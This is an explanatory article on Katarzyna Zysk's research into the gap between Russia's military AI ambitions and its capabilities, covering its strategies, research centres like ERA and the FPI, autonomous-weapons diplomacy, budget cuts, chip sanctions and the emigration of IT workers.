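# Katarzyna Zysk on the gap between Russia's military AI ambitions and its capabilities

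## Who is Katarzyna Zysk, and what gap do they describe?

Katarzyna Zysk is a professor at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies in Oslo who works on international relations and contemporary history. Zysk has written at length about Russia's attempts to bring artificial intelligence into its armed forces, and uses "defence AI" to mean robot weapons as well as software that sorts intelligence, proposes plans to commanders, runs logistics or checks aircraft parts on a production line. Zysk argues that Russia wants more from this technology than its economy, industry and institutions can deliver, but that NATO would be wrong to dismiss the effort, because Russian engineers can add useful pieces of AI to existing weapons.

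### The writings and their sources

Katarzyna Zysk joined the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, part of the Norwegian Defence University College, in 2007 and was its deputy director from 2017 to 2021, according to the institute's staff profile, *Katarzyna Zysk*. Zysk received a doctorate in 2006 for work on NATO enlargement and has since mostly studied Russian military strategy, nuclear weapons, the Russian navy and the Arctic, with AI as one topic among several. This background shows in Zysk's writing on AI, which is mainly about how states and armies change and only a little about algorithms.

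The series opens with a 2020 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, in a special issue on defence innovation that Zysk co-edited. The article reappeared in 2022 in a book that Zysk also co-edited. Zysk wrote the chapter on military research in Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues' *Advanced military technology in Russia* (2021), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House. *Is Russia a threat in emerging and disruptive technologies?* (2022), Zysk's policy brief for the NATO Defense College, came out three months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Emerging and disruptive technologies is NATO's term for new technologies, including AI, that may change how wars are fought. The fullest statement of the argument is Zysk's *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (2023), a study for the Defense AI Observatory at the Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg. Zysk revised it as a chapter for *The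 Very Long Game*, a 2024 Springer book on defence AI.

The staff profile also lists a 2023 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute in London, "Struggling, Not Crumbling", whose title fairly summarises Zysk's view. The Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies lists titles for 2025 and 2026 on nuclear doctrine, relations with Russia, and Svalbard. Zysk's account of Russian defence AI therefore stops around the beginning of 2024, and testing it against later events requires other sources.

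Zysk works from open Russian material: presidential decrees, defence ministry web pages, speeches, interviews with officials, military journals and newspapers. Zysk admits that many important documents remain secret, and that officials advertise some programmes to influence foreign audiences. The 2020 article warns that the reality does not always match the rhetoric. Mathieu Boulègue makes the same complaint in the introduction to the Chatham House paper by Bendett and colleagues, writing that "the message itself becomes the weapon" in the case of the nuclear-capable "super weapons" that Putin unveiled in March 2018.

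Russian leaders often announce their ambitions for military AI in public, with some exaggeration, but what the armed forces can actually do is much harder to see. Anyone who uses open sources to measure the gap could overstate it by taking speeches at face value, or understate it by believing promotional material about Russian systems.

### The thesis in both halves

Zysk thinks Russia is unlikely to become a global leader in AI under current circumstances. By early 2023 its forces had deployed few AI-enabled systems, which Zysk took as a sign that the field was still in its early stages. Zysk attributes Russia's weakness in AI to corruption, heavy bureaucracy, weak property rights and a research system that the government directs from the top. Only systemic reform would fix these problems, and Zysk does not expect it from the present regime. The war has added sanctions and emigration to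 these problems.

Yet in the same study Zysk expects Russian AI-enabled systems to pose an increasing challenge to the United States, NATO and the European Union. In the chapter for Bendett and colleagues, Zysk describes three tracks of Russian military research. Russia refurbishes its established nuclear and conventional weapons, pursues risky projects with novel technologies, and fits some of the results into the established weapons. The third track is the reason for the warning to NATO. A missile or radio jammer that already works gets better at recognising targets or sorting signals, so the army improves without Russia first having to lead the world in any technology. Military writers call such an addition a force multiplier because it makes the existing force more capable.

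Boulègue argues that Russian military technology only needs to be good enough to contest and deny a stronger opponent's advantage. By that standard, the gap between Russian and American AI laboratories matters less than whether a particular Russian jammer can silence a particular Western radio. Zysk points out that many Russian programmes target the command networks, satellites and other infrastructure on which NATO's way of fighting depends. Russia is also using AI in cyber and influence operations, which offer an inexpensive way around an opponent's strengths.

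Zysk argues that the armed forces will get the full benefit of AI only if they also work it into their doctrine and operational concepts, and the fighting in Ukraine exposed an institution that still resists change. Although progress had been incremental up to then, Zysk does not rule out a sudden jump in the 2021 chapter, because research on breakthrough technologies can be non-linear. This caution is reasonable, but a forecast that allows for a jump at any moment is difficult to prove wrong.

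### Hope, fear and a long list of priorities

Zysk finds two motives at work together. One is the hope that breakthrough technologies might bring Russia a military advantage relatively soon. Russian officials accept that matching the United States and NATO weapon for weapon would take much longer with the resources they have. Putin argued in 2021 that AI could produce a qualitative leap in hypersonic weapons, lasers and robotics, fields in which Russia already had programmes.

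The other motive is fear that rivals will master AI first. Some Russian officials and military writers worry that an opponent with better AI could find weaknesses in Russia's defences and win a conflict before it had openly begun, or could upset the strategic balance and so threaten the state's existence. In the brief for the NATO Defense College, Zysk writes that Russian leaders, including Putin, believe a nation must ride the technological wave or be crushed by it. According to Zysk, Moscow has therefore concluded that it has no real choice about pursuing AI.

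Both motives can grow stronger when Russian AI development goes badly, because a country that falls behind has more to fear and more need of a shortcut. Zysk sees this happening in the war, where heavy losses of soldiers and equipment, scarce technology and an economic crisis hold back AI development but also make it look more attractive. So setbacks won't necessarily lead Russia to close the gap by lowering its ambitions.

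Speeches about existential stakes don't show whether the fear is sincere, because such talk also helps agencies win budgets. The planning documents are better evidence. Russia adopted two concepts for military robots in 2014, a science strategy in 2016 that named AI and machine learning as priorities, a national AI strategy in 2019, and a concept for developing and using weapons with AI in July 2022. The 2022 concept appears to be secret, and the government would have had little reason to hide it if it only wanted to impress an audience.

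Moscow has given few details of the lessons it draws from Ukraine, so Zysk infers what the armed forces want AI to do from investment choices and official rhetoric. The priorities include command and control (the people, procedures and systems through which commanders receive information and direct forces), communications, and faster decisions at all levels. They also include nuclear and high-precision weapons, air defence, early warning, electronic warfare, space systems, and unmanned vehicles for reconnaissance, rescue, targeting and attack. Others are logistics, arms manufacture, offensive cyber operations and influence operations.

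That list covers almost everything an army does, which makes it a poor guide to priorities. Putin came closer to ranking them at a defence ministry board meeting in 2022. He said that the most effective weapons act quickly and almost automatically. He asked for a wide range of AI-enabled unmanned vehicles that could operate in swarms and feed one reconnaissance network, and he wanted the drones' information to reach every soldier in the near future. Better drones became an "urgent task" for the arms industry in 2023.

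### The 2019 strategy and the growth forecasts

In October 2019, Putin signed the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence, which runs to 2030. Sberbank, Russia's largest state-owned bank, played a key role in drafting it. The bank's chief executive, German Gref, was also responsible for that month's AI roadmap, a plan for moving particular technologies from research to market. Moscow was counting on the civilian economy for much of the technology, which helps explain why a bank helped draft a strategy with military consequences.

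The government concedes in the strategy that Russia lags behind the United States and China, but maintains that it has the potential to join the global leaders. Zysk reports goals for investment, research, infrastructure, education and law, and for recruiting talent into the military and security services. The government wanted 50 per cent more state and private organisations to take part in technological innovation. It also wanted a high-performance export sector, above all in manufacturing and agriculture, and a significant improvement in Russian AI by 2024.

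These targets make it hard to judge whether the strategy worked, even now that the 2024 date has passed. "Significant" is not quantified, and the number of innovating organisations could rise by half without any of them producing a good AI system. Russia's ambition meanwhile grew. At a conference in Moscow in November 2022, Putin spoke of bringing AI into every national development project and state programme.

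Much of this ambition rests on economic forecasts. According to Zysk, Putin claims that AI could add 1.2 per cent a year to world economic growth, twice the effect of information technology at the start of the century. In 2022 Gref said that AI raises indicators such as speed, quality and economic efficiency five- to sevenfold, and that it could add 1 per cent to Russia's GDP as early as 2025.

Zysk finds it unclear whether the estimates accounted for the damage from the war and sanctions. Putin's figure is also a weak argument for Russian spending because it describes a worldwide gain. Most of that gain might go to the countries ahead in AI, and Russia is behind them according to its own strategy.

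The forecasts are relevant to Russia's military ambitions because they influenced how the country pursued innovation. Leaders expected defence research and the civilian economy to benefit each other, and they built links between the two based partly on the American model. Zysk sees no evidence that they considered how differently such links might work under Russia's political, economic and legal system.

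### Automation and "intellectualization"

Russian progress in AI is hard to judge partly because the official definition is so broad. It covers technology that can imitate human cognition and perform intellectual tasks at least as well as people do. The Russian military dictionary also lists uses, including recognising and analysing information, recommending decisions, and automatically creating and issuing commands. It describes AI as a basis for automated control systems as well, a description that could include much older military computing.

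Russian specialists do have a sharper distinction, which Zysk takes from the researchers Anya Fink and Anna Nadibaidze. *Avtomatizatsiya*, or automation, covers automated, remotely controlled and semi-autonomous weapons. *Intellektualizatsiya*, or "intellectualization", means building in machine learning and related techniques so that a system can adapt and make decisions in changing situations somewhat as a person would. For example, two weapons might both choose their own targets. One follows a rule an engineer wrote, such as "attack the largest radar echo". The other uses a program that has learned what a tank looks like from thousands of pictures. They may behave alike, but only the second uses machine learning.

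Russia is much stronger in automation than in machine learning for weapons, because it has worked on automation since Soviet times and machine learning is newer. Zysk's examples of automation include the Perimetr nuclear command system, the Granit anti-ship missile with its on-board computer, and the Don-2N radar station near Moscow, which automatically detects incoming warheads and passes the data to anti-missile launchers.

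Russia appears to have decades of experience and a large arsenal of AI weapons if all of these count as AI, but most of that lead disappears if only machine learning counts. The confusion helps a government that wants to impress, though it may not be deliberate, since the dictionary definition makes it easy. Zysk draws the distinction but still lists a remote-controlled combat module among the military robots with an AI component, and often relies on Russian reports for what a given system contains. A long list of Russian "AI-enabled" weapons is therefore weak evidence of AI capability unless we know which ones use machine learning.

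The upper end of the scale is also unclear. Russian descriptions of "intellectualization" include self-learning, self-improvement and even self-programming. A drone can carry an image recogniser that its makers trained beforehand and that doesn't change in flight. This is machine learning, and it may be very useful, but it is much less than a machine that improves itself in combat.

### Autonomous weapons

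Zysk calls Russia's position on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, ambiguous. Russia's official stance is that losing meaningful human control over such weapons is inadmissible, and that the operator or whoever programmed them is responsible for their use. The defence ministry's research appears to follow a similar line. *Russian Military Debates AI Development and Use* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives "human-in-the-loop", meaning that a person takes part in the decision, as the ministry's guiding approach to managing uncrewed systems.

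Russia endorses human control in principle, but it systematically opposes legally binding international instruments that would prohibit the development and use of autonomous weapons. It also argues that criteria for "meaningful" control are hard to set without politicising the issue. These positions leave Moscow free to decide for itself what counts as control. In Zysk's reading, Russia holds them partly because it fears that restrictions could slow its AI development while rivals pressed on.

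In July 2022 Russia's representatives also told the United Nations that autonomous weapons can outperform human operators because they lack human weaknesses, which they said included panic, revenge, prejudice, fear, and moral and religious attitudes. It is strange to call moral attitudes a weakness, since they sometimes stop a soldier from carrying out an unlawful order. The diplomats added that greater accuracy would mean fewer strikes on civilians. The argument is serious in general, and people outside Russia make it too, but Zysk thinks it sounds shallow from a state that has systematically targeted civilians in Ukraine.

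Vitaly Davydov, deputy head of the Advanced Research Foundation, the Russian agency for risky military research, said in 2020 that it was only a matter of time before robots replaced soldiers on the battlefield. Zysk cites the remark in the chapter for Bendett and colleagues as typical of official thinking. Davydov spoke of robots with various degrees of autonomy, so the remark does not directly contradict human control, but it is hard to see how a person could approve each shot in a battle where machines are used for their speed.

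Domestic rules do little to restrain Russia's development of military AI. The 2019 strategy called for ethical norms on how people and AI interact, and Russia approved a national code of AI ethics two years later. Zysk notes that the code consists of recommendations and applies only to civilian AI, and concludes that ethical limits are unlikely to affect Russian development much under the present regime. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from another Washington think tank, describes a deliberately soft approach to AI regulation, in which the government favors experiments and selective restrictions over formal legislation while tightening central control over who deploys the technology.

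## How does Russia organise military AI research, and why does Zysk think the system holds it back?

Russia's military AI research follows a state-led innovation model, in which the government chooses, funds and directs the work. The state sets up special research centres to pursue the technologies its leaders consider important, and officials expect these centres to draw in universities and companies that would otherwise have little to do with the armed forces. This collaboration is fairly new. Russia inherited the idea of science cities from the Soviet Union, but its military researchers traditionally worked apart from business.

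In March 2018 the defence ministry held a conference that illustrates this model. Officials, academics and people from industry issued ten recommendations, including an AI laboratory at ERA, the research town that the ministry was about to open, and a national AI centre. Zysk reports that the laboratory followed in September 2019 and a government AI centre in September 2022. Founding an institution is relatively easy in such a system, since a presidential decree was enough to create ERA.

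### The centres and who runs them

The Advanced Research Foundation, known by its Russian initials FPI, is the older of the two main centres. Russia created it in 2012, and Russian officials compared it with DARPA, the US agency that funds speculative military research. By 2020 it had 40 projects under way, including the Marker, an unmanned ground vehicle meant to navigate on its own and cooperate with other unmanned machines.

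ERA, at Anapa on the Black Sea coast, works directly for the armed forces. It combines laboratories and training with a workshop that can print prototypes in plastic, metal or ceramics, so a team can turn an idea into a small batch of hardware on one site. Andrei Morozov, a deputy head of ERA, has said that almost all of its research uses AI as a tool for other goals. In the 2021 Chatham House chapter, Zysk describes a crowded chain of command. A deputy prime minister chaired ERA's council, and the president of the Kurchatov Institute, a large state laboratory best known for nuclear physics, managed its research. Military bodies provided scientific leadership, and a defence ministry directorate coordinated the work.

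That directorate, now called the Main Directorate of Innovative Development, dates from 2013. Its staff support research projects, watch for foreign technologies that might threaten Russia, and maintain a network of more than 1,200 companies, universities and other bodies. In 2021 the ministry added a separate AI department under Vasily Yelistratov, because the ministry's role in putting AI to practical use still seemed too small. Yelistratov wanted a database of AI technologies so that the department could recommend some of them to the defence sector. Projects that pass the department's examination go to ERA for testing.

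Much of Russia's software talent works in civilian companies. In this sector the government relies on Sberbank, which had already drawn up the AI roadmap. In November 2019 the bank led the founding of the AI Russia Alliance, whose other members included the internet companies Yandex, Mail.ru and VKontakte, the oil company Gazprom Neft and a state investment fund. The alliance's stated aims concern education, research and the commercial market, so it is at best an indirect source of military technology.

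### What the centres have delivered

Most of the published figures measure activity rather than how many military units used the results. A defence ministry commission assessed 120 projects in 2019 and approved 42 of them. By September 2022 the innovation directorate had supported more than 500 projects and planned to complete 222 of them that year.

Zysk found that others had already developed several of the FPI's best-known early projects. She credits the humanoid robot Fedor to the state space corporation Roskosmos, and robots for exploring the seabed to the Rubin design bureau. Soviet researchers had experimented with liquid breathing, another FPI project, since the 1980s. Russian leaders had presented the FPI as a source of breakthroughs, but its early publicity rested partly on older work. An agency can reasonably take over a good idea from elsewhere, and DARPA also pays outsiders to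 do its research. The FPI's programmes have since broadened.

ERA's list of partners is a rough measure of how far it reached civilian talent. According to official data that Zysk cited in 2020, ERA had 257 partners, of which 80 per cent were defence firms, 18 per cent scientific institutions and 2 per cent non-profit organisations. The data had no separate category for civilian companies. On these figures, most of ERA's partners already belonged to the arms industry, though Zysk's 2021 chapter names a few outsiders, such as the solar panel maker Hevel. Counting partners also doesn't measure how much each one contributes, and one good university laboratory may contribute more than many defence firms.

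Colonel Vyacheslav Presnukhin, a former head of the ministry's innovation directorate, admitted in 2014 that industry had built many robots without considering what the armed services needed. The products were largely useless. A later head, Major-General Andrei Goncharov, reported that the directorate had since established communication with the military commands and sent its staff to exercises and trials.

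### Why pressure from the top is not enough

Scholars of military innovation generally regard armed forces as large bureaucracies that resist change by design, so someone has to push them to innovate. Russia's political and military leaders have done so since the reforms of 2008, and Zysk credits them with making the military more open to new technology.

But the same leadership controls the money, and Zysk thinks it is more likely to choose projects by political criteria than to pick the most competitive ideas. The manager of a state laboratory therefore has more to gain from pleasing a minister than from beating a rival, and little reason to risk an expensive failure. Corruption also diverts funds, red tape slows projects, and inventors who cannot enforce their patents may never profit from their inventions. Even Sberbank's German Gref has warned that "where there is no competition, there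 is no innovation", and competition shrank further when foreign technology companies left after the 2022 invasion.

The claim about political selection is plausible, but Zysk gives little direct evidence for it. In support, she cites a chapter she published in 2015, before ERA or the national AI strategy existed. She names no promising AI project that lost out to a politically favoured one, though secrecy may explain why.

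The wider claim that the state uses its resources badly has better support. Leonid Gokhberg, who directs a statistics institute at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, attributes Russia's stagnating innovation more to inefficient use of funds than to a shortage of them. The Global Innovation Index, which ranks whole economies, is harder to interpret. Russia rose from 62nd place in 2013 to 43rd in 2016, then slipped to 47th by 2020. Corruption and state control were also present during the rise, so they can't explain the whole pattern.

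CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* adds newer evidence from military software. The defence ministry still relies on Soviet-era state institutes that are good at missiles and radio jammers but lack the people and methods for modern software. Before programming starts, officials survey what a system must do, still largely with paper questionnaires, and developers often receive the answers late or incomplete. CSIS concludes that the obstacles are more organisational than technological, which is close to Presnukhin's complaint about the robots more than ten years earlier.

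Orders from above have worked better for setting standards, which the ministry can do without knowing much about what a particular drone crew needs. In 2013 it adopted Astra Linux, a Russian operating system, as the common platform for its automated command systems.

### Small changes to old weapons

A broader study, Chatham House's *Russia's struggle to modernize its military industry* (2025), reaches a diagnosis much like Zysk's. It finds that military research is overcentralised and that secrecy and mutual distrust largely cut it off from civilians. Outside a few fields such as drones, Russia has few small technology firms that the arms industry could absorb. Russian designers can produce new blueprints without much difficulty, but the industry struggles to turn them into working systems. Most innovation therefore consists of fitting new technology into proven older weapons, which Chatham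 House calls "retain-and-adapt".

Zysk thinks this practice should worry NATO. Chatham House sees it as a sign of decline in an industry that struggles to build genuinely new systems. The institute expects poorer components and the loss of scientists to lead to "innovation stagnation".

Both could be right over different periods. New software might improve an old drone within months, but it can only partly make up for an ageing engine or radar. Chatham House expects Russian weapons to remain good enough to threaten Ukraine while falling behind Western and Chinese technology in the long term. Its agreement with Zysk is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Chatham House published Zysk's 2021 chapter and the 2025 study describes the same institutions in similar terms.

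### Copying America and China

Russia borrowed much of its model from abroad. It patterned the FPI partly on DARPA and promoted the Skolkovo innovation centre, created in 2009, as a Russian Silicon Valley, though Zysk calls the results less than impressive. She also sees possible inspiration from China's military-civilian fusion, in which science parks connect to the campuses of large military universities.

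Zysk thinks Russia copied organisations such as DARPA without the conditions that made them work. DARPA can give a problem to competing companies and universities that can protect their inventions, raise private money and sell the results elsewhere. A Russian agency with the same mission has far fewer such partners.

Authoritarian rule and state planning are not enough to explain Russia's weakness in AI. China's government is also authoritarian, directs research from above and has had trouble with corruption and patents, yet Chinese companies build some of the world's best AI models. CSIS reports that Russian developers adapt China's Qwen and DeepSeek, as well as Western models such as Llama and Mistral, instead of building large models from scratch. Zysk also sees one advantage in authoritarian rule, because weak data protection lets the Russian government order its regions to collect data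 for training AI.

Commercial companies are a more likely explanation. Qwen comes from Alibaba, which earns its money from online shopping and cloud computing and has to compete for customers. Russia has similar companies, but their market is much weaker. In *Frontline AI*, the journalist Ksenia Buksha cites a study commissioned by the Russian government in 2021 that found weak venture capital, few sales abroad, slow adoption by business and government, and a poor link between ideas and products.

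CSIS finds a similar pattern within Russia, where AI has worked best in companies that serve both civilian and military customers, because they have more varied data and more chances to test their software. This comparison supports Zysk's points about competition and the link between research and business more than her point about autocracy itself. It also suggests that Russia could improve its military AI without the change of political system that Zysk thinks unlikely, although it would still lack China's enormous home market.

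### Officers, doctrine and organisation

An army can waste good new technology if it keeps fighting as it did before. Suppose a drone's software finds an enemy gun within seconds. If the crew has to report through several headquarters and wait for permission to fire, the gun may have moved before permission arrives. The army gains speed only if its doctrine lets a junior officer act on the report and its organisation connects the drone crew to an artillery battery. It also has to recruit people who can run and update the software.

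Russian military education has made such changes harder. SCEEUS, a Stockholm research centre, reports in *Russia’s Way of War Part 3* (2025) that military academies kept teaching a doctrine for a mass mobilised army that no longer existed. CSIS's *Russia’s Cap on Partner Aid* describes training based on memorisation, officers who dislike delegating, and institutions that reward loyalty over competence. These accounts support Zysk's view that the military remains conservative and help explain why it needs so much pressure from above.

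The Polish diplomat Dominik Jankowski took a more favourable view in CSIS's *Russia and the Technological Race in an Era of Great Power Competition* (2021). He argued that Russia's advantage had always been its ability to match technology with suitable concepts and command structures, and to test them in real operations. Russia's failures in 2022 are strong evidence against this, though some later changes support it.

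In August 2024 the defence minister ordered the creation of Rubicon, a centre for advanced unmanned technologies. *Inside Rubicon* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) describes it as partly a reaction to Ukraine's drone units. Arrangements confirmed in 2025 made Rubicon's parent directorate the main buyer of drones that do not need an airfield, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia’s Unmanned Systems Forces Become Wildcard in Moscow’s Military Modernization*. *Russia’s Changes in the Conduct of War Based on Lessons from Ukraine* documents how the military has also built wartime innovations in attack drones and drone defences into its doctrine, force structure and arms industry. Zysk allowed for such a shift in 2023, when she expected combat experience and a younger generation to make AI easier to adopt.

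Rubicon also shows that Russia can copy successfully in the right conditions. FPRI's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) finds that Ukraine usually innovates first, while Russia copies its advances and scales them up effectively. A minister could start Rubicon by order because the army already had soldiers to assign to it and could test the results at the front every day. Skolkovo and ERA had to attract civilian specialists and companies that had other options, and neither could find out as quickly which ideas worked.

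## How short is Russia of money, chips and skilled people?

Zysk thinks Russia is short of money, chips and skilled people, though perhaps not of data. The evidence is strongest for a shortage of advanced chips. The evidence on money comes almost entirely from civilian programmes, which may be a poor guide to what the armed forces can spend.

### Money

The Russian government does not publish what it spends on military AI. Even if its accounts were open, outsiders would struggle to work out the sum, because AI is usually one component of a larger programme. The budget for a new drone, for example, might not list software separately. Zysk therefore looks at the general state of the economy and the funding of civilian AI.

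The AI roadmap is the clearest example. In the 2019 version, officials estimated that Russia would need to spend 56.8 billion roubles on AI over four years, or 14.2 billion a year. In the December 2022 version, the government planned to spend about 24.6 billion over seven years, or roughly 3.5 billion a year, which is about 75 per cent less per year than the 2019 estimate.

Officials had also counted on money from outside the state budget. In 2019 they expected 334 billion roubles of it, but in 2022 they expected only 111 billion, again over the longer period.

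| Billion roubles a year | 2019 roadmap | 2022 roadmap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State budget | 14.2 | 3.5 | −75% |
| Other sources | 83.5 | 15.9 | −81% |

These are plans, and the government may have spent more or less. The 2019 figures may also have been far too optimistic. Officials then expected the domestic market for AI technology to reach 160 billion roubles by 2024, but three years later they put it at 14 billion. The war and sanctions probably explain some of the difference, but officials also seem to have been correcting a bad forecast.

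Civilian funding was in trouble before the full-scale invasion and the sanctions of 2022. In August 2020 Russian media reported that the government had cut the budget of the federal AI project during the pandemic by 78 per cent, from 124.8 billion roubles to 27.7 billion. The project was supposed to carry out the national strategy. Adding this cut to the fall in the roadmap figures could count the same money twice, since the two plans may cover some of the same work. Some of the available money also went unspent. In 2019 the communications ministry used only 73.3 per cent of its allocation for the Digital Economy programme, which included the AI project. This fits Gokhberg's view that waste of research money is a bigger problem for Russia than a shortage of it.

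The budget of the Advanced Research Foundation (FPI) relates more closely to military research. It fell from 3.8 billion roubles in 2013 to 3.3 billion in 2014. The government had meant to raise it to 4.5 billion in each of the next two years, but cut it by 10 per cent instead. The government later planned to hold the budget steady in 2017 and 2018, but it fell from 3.8 billion to 3.4 billion. Zysk put the FPI's budget at $50–60 million a year in 2020, when the latest figure for its American model, DARPA, was $3.4 billion, about 60 times as much. The FPI was also supposed to help pay for ERA's main projects.

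This comparison is a weak guide to spending on AI in particular, because both agencies fund many other kinds of research. A Russian engineer also costs less than an American one, so the gap in work done is probably smaller than 60 to 1. Most Russian research money never passes through the FPI. *Russian AI Research 2010 to 2018*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts Russia's total spending on research and development at $36–42 billion in 2018, among the ten highest in the world. The defence ministry and the state arms companies may well spend more on military AI than the FPI does.

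Zysk says it is unclear whether the armed forces suffered cuts like those in the civilian sector, but their overall budget rose. The government planned to raise the share of state spending for the military and security services from 24 per cent in 2022 to about 33 per cent, or 9.5 trillion roubles, in 2023. The annual gap between the two roadmaps is 10.7 billion roubles, about 0.1 per cent of that sum. The defence ministry could easily have covered the gap, but it may not have done so, since a country at war also has to buy shells and pay soldiers.

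So a lack of money probably explains less of Russia's weakness in military AI than the civilian cuts suggest. The cuts can still hurt the armed forces indirectly, because Moscow relies on civilian companies and universities for much of its AI technology. A weaker civilian sector will have less to offer the military, however large the defense budget is.

### Chips and foreign parts

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting millions or billions of numbers until its answers improve. Graphics processors suit this work because they can do thousands of simple calculations at once, and developers of the largest models connect thousands of them in a data centre. Using a trained model takes far less computing. A drone can recognise vehicles with a small onboard processor, even if its software was trained on a much more powerful machine. A shortage of advanced chips should therefore hurt Russia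 more when it tries to build large models of its own than when it fits a small, finished model to an existing weapon.

Russia already depended on foreign technology before the present sanctions. During the military reforms that began in 2008, the defence ministry turned to Israel for drones, Italy for infantry vehicles and France for assault ships, partly to save years of development at home. A new leadership under Sergei Shoigu largely reversed this policy in 2013 and promised to favour Russian manufacturers. Zysk wrote in 2020 that the arms industry had lobbied for the change and the leadership also feared relying too much on foreign technology.

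The fear soon proved justified when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and sanctions and the end of defence cooperation exposed its reliance on Ukrainian gas turbines, German diesel engines and electronics from the United States, France and Germany. The government paid to develop domestic substitutes and found some components in China. But substitutes took time to develop, and Zysk warned that they could cost more and work less well.

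The restrictions of 2022 went much further. According to the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP, 2023), they cover a wide range of advanced commercial technologies as well as military ones. They also apply to Russian research institutes, which makes it harder for scientists there to work with foreign colleagues. Many companies left Russia without being legally required to. *A Technological Divorce* (2022), by CNA, an American research organisation that follows Russian military AI closely, notes that most large multinationals withdrew to protect their reputations. CNA predicted lasting harm to Russian AI. Nvidia, the main maker of AI processors, suspended its Russian sales.

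Designing its own chips gave Russia little protection. The Russian Analytical Digest (2023) reports that two Russian chip firms had relied on the factories of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and a firm that loses its only manufacturer can't deliver chips even if it owns the designs.

In January 2023 the Ministry of Digital Development argued that sanctions had not complicated the work of Russian AI companies, because most algorithms are open source and anyone can download and modify them. It conceded that foreign services had blocked some developers' accounts and that some programming communities had an "ambiguous" attitude to Russians. But Zysk calls the situation "rather bleak", since most of the organisations that carry out the federal AI projects are under sanctions and probably have difficulty getting advanced microprocessors.

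The ministry was partly right about software. CSIS has found that Russian developers adapt free Chinese and Western models. This spares them the most expensive part of the training, but they still need processors to run the models, and retraining a model on military images takes more computing power than simply using it. Open source therefore makes the chip shortage less damaging but doesn't end it. DFRLab's *Russia’s digital tech isolationism* (2024), a study from the Atlantic Council in Washington, finds that companies across the Russian technology sector have likewise replaced foreign software more successfully than foreign hardware.

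Russia's own chip industry is far from filling the gap. The government began a drive for domestic production in 2021, and Shagina and Kilcrease (2022), in *Can Russia Rebuild Its Tech Sector with China's Help?*, judged the results meagre after about a year. That was too early to expect much, because chip factories take years to build. But in 2025 Chatham House found that domestic production and import substitution were still failing to meet the arms industry's requirements, and that the industry depended heavily on suppliers in third countries to replace essential Western-made components.

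According to *Microelectronics in Russia*, a report by the Moscow consultancy Yakov & Partners, the urgent task is to meet critical demand for chips of 90 nanometres and above. Chipmakers name generations of their technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Leading manufacturers introduced the 90-nanometre generation in the early 2000s, whereas today's best AI processors belong to generations of about 5 nanometres or less. Few Russian companies can take a chip through the full production cycle. The best known are Mikron and Angstrem.

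Old chips can still control a motor or run a radio, and many weapons need nothing better. The consultancy expects Russian demand to double within five years, to 60,000 wafers a month (a wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts its chips), and to pass 100,000 in the early 2030s. Even if Russian factories met that demand with old technology, developers would still have to get processors for training large models from abroad.

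Russia still obtains restricted parts. Zysk reported in 2024 that it had evaded sanctions to some degree and had doubled its production of missiles and tanks since before the invasion. This is good evidence that export controls have not stopped the arms industry, but weaker evidence that Russia can get the chips it needs for AI. A missile needs only a few fairly ordinary chips, while a large training centre needs thousands of the scarcest ones and a steady supply of spares.

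China is the obvious source of help. The two countries have expanded their joint research since 2016 in fields that include robotics, telecommunications and microelectronics, and in 2020 they began a two-year programme of scientific and technological cooperation. Zysk nevertheless describes the cooperation as fairly limited, with China increasingly the dominant partner. The pandemic shifted much of it towards health and biotechnology. American export controls also restrict China's own access to advanced technology, so it has less to share, and Chinese companies that lack enough advanced processors for their own models have little reason to send them to Russia.

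Russian leaders dislike this dependence for the same reasons they turned away from Western suppliers in 2013. A foreign component could hide a security flaw, and a foreign government could stop the supply. Zysk thinks Russia has few other options, and cites its purchases of Iranian drones and Chinese electronics in 2022 as signs of pragmatism.

Chatham House wants Western governments to add to these difficulties. It argues that a restricted arms industry and shortages of advanced weapons would leave Russia unable to compete militarily with NATO in the long term, although it could still wage low-intensity warfare. This forecast applies only partly to military AI. Export controls on chips can hold back large models for years, but they are unlikely to stop Russia from using small image-recognition models on cheap drones, because these models need little computing power.

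### Computing power and data

Russia already had few powerful computers before the invasion. The Carnegie Moscow Center counted three Russian machines among the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers around 2020, against 228 in China, 117 in the United States and 29 in Japan. The list is incomplete, since owners submit their machines voluntarily and a secret military computer would not appear on it. The count also ignores differences in power between the listed machines. But missing machines are unlikely to account for a difference this large. Dear (2019), in *Will Russia Rule the World Through AI?*, thought that neither Russia's limited commercial software base nor its state-controlled research was likely to support the Kremlin's ambitions.

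Sanctions have not stopped Russia from building supercomputers. In August 2023 Moscow State University opened a new one, partly to train large AI models. Putin had also announced plans for "sovereign" cloud technologies, which would let Russian organisations rent computing power without relying on foreign companies. But the computing power available would still be limited by the processors the cloud's owners could buy.

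Zysk says much less about a shortage of data, since she counts loose data protection among Russia's advantages. In 2020 she pointed out that the 2019 strategy gives state bodies priority access to large data sets, and she expected that privacy would rarely be an obstacle.

The state's easy access to data is probably only a small advantage for weapons. To train a drone to tell a tank from a tractor, developers need thousands of correctly labelled pictures taken from the right height, in different seasons and through smoke. Hospital records and traffic statistics won't help with that. An authoritarian government can order officials to hand over files, but someone still has to sort and label them carefully. Loose privacy rules are more useful for surveillance, where the state wants to recognise its own citizens and already holds their photographs.

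### People

The best-known estimate of the emigration, from an industry group called the Russian Association of Electronic Communications, is that 50,000 to 70,000 IT workers had left the country by late March 2022, a month after the invasion (Fortune, 2022). The group blamed sanctions that had cut workers off from the technologies they needed for their jobs. An industry group that wants government support has a reason to stress such losses, and the figure covers all IT workers, only some of whom knew anything about AI. Some of those who left may also have gone home later. According to Zysk, the exodus accelerated after Putin announced a mobilisation in September.

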